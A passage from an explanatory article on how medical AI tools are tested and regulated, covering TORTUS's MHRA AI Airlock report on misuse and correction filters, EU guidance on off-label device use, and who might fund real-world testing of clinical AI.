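The instruction filter helped in the test cases, but the company found no reliable effect in its statistical analysis of real consultations, where doctors rarely tried to misuse the tool. Testing only in the laboratory would therefore have overstated the filter's value. The other filter worked in both settings, but even with both filters on, about a fifth of real notes still had a problem.

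These figures call for caution because TORTUS ran the tests itself, and MHRA says an AI judge is not sufficient as the only check. The 39 percent also doesn't mean the tool offered a diagnosis in two of every five consultations. Most people would call many of the flagged passages errors rather than a new use of the product.

TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* shows what a vendor can learn from its own traffic. The company reports that from September to December 2025 it ran its correction tool in the background on more than 130,000 consultations, without changing the notes that doctors received. No hospital could collect evidence on that scale. But logs record only the system's inputs and outputs. To find out whether an output was right, someone has to link the log to the patient's later records, with safeguards for privacy.

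European law already requires device makers to look for off-label use. Team-NB's *Data generated from ‘Off-Label’ Use of a device* (2022) explains how to do this. Team-NB represents notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices before sale in the EU, and still listed the advice as active in June 2026. A maker must check whether doctors repeatedly use its device outside the approved purpose, include both favourable and unfavourable results in its evaluation, and reduce the risk of misuse. It should also ask whether the new use meets a genuine medical need.

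A maker that wants to widen its product's stated purpose should run a formal study, because records of off-label use are usually too weak to support the change. Doctors collect these records without a protocol, so even thousands of cases may carry little more weight than individual case reports. Chatbot logs have the same weakness. A million conversations about children's doses would show that doctors want this use tested, but not that the doses were safe.

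American vendors have less reason to look for failures, because a record of them could help an injured patient prove that the vendor should have warned doctors.

### Who would pay to test AI?

A device maker will pay for a test that opens a new market, as Gleamer did when it sought clearance for the use of its fracture software in children. The vendor of a general-purpose model already sells to doctors without such a test. A good result might bring in a few more customers, but a bad one could drive some away and give patients' lawyers evidence.

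Hospitals have a stronger reason to test because they may be liable for choosing a poor tool. But each hospital that tests alone repeats others' work, and the smallest hospitals can't afford testing. Malpractice insurers, which pay for the injuries, could offer lower premiums to hospitals that test and share their results.

Governments can fund testing that nobody else will pay for. Britain is spending £1.2 million a year on the AI Airlock until 2029, according to the MHRA. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a larger change, which an independent commission proposed in September 2026. New AI models would start under close supervision and be allowed wider use if they performed well on real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring and a public, searchable record of safety incidents. The government has not yet responded.

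Copying the six-month patent extension that rewards paediatric drug studies would probably achieve little for AI. Extending a drug patent is valuable because it keeps competitors out, but a rival AI company can release a better model within weeks. Extra payment from insurers, like Medicare's for stroke software, would be a closer equivalent, because a vendor could earn it only by showing that patients benefit. Such payment would work for products that hospitals bill for, but not for a chatbot that a doctor consults on her own phone.
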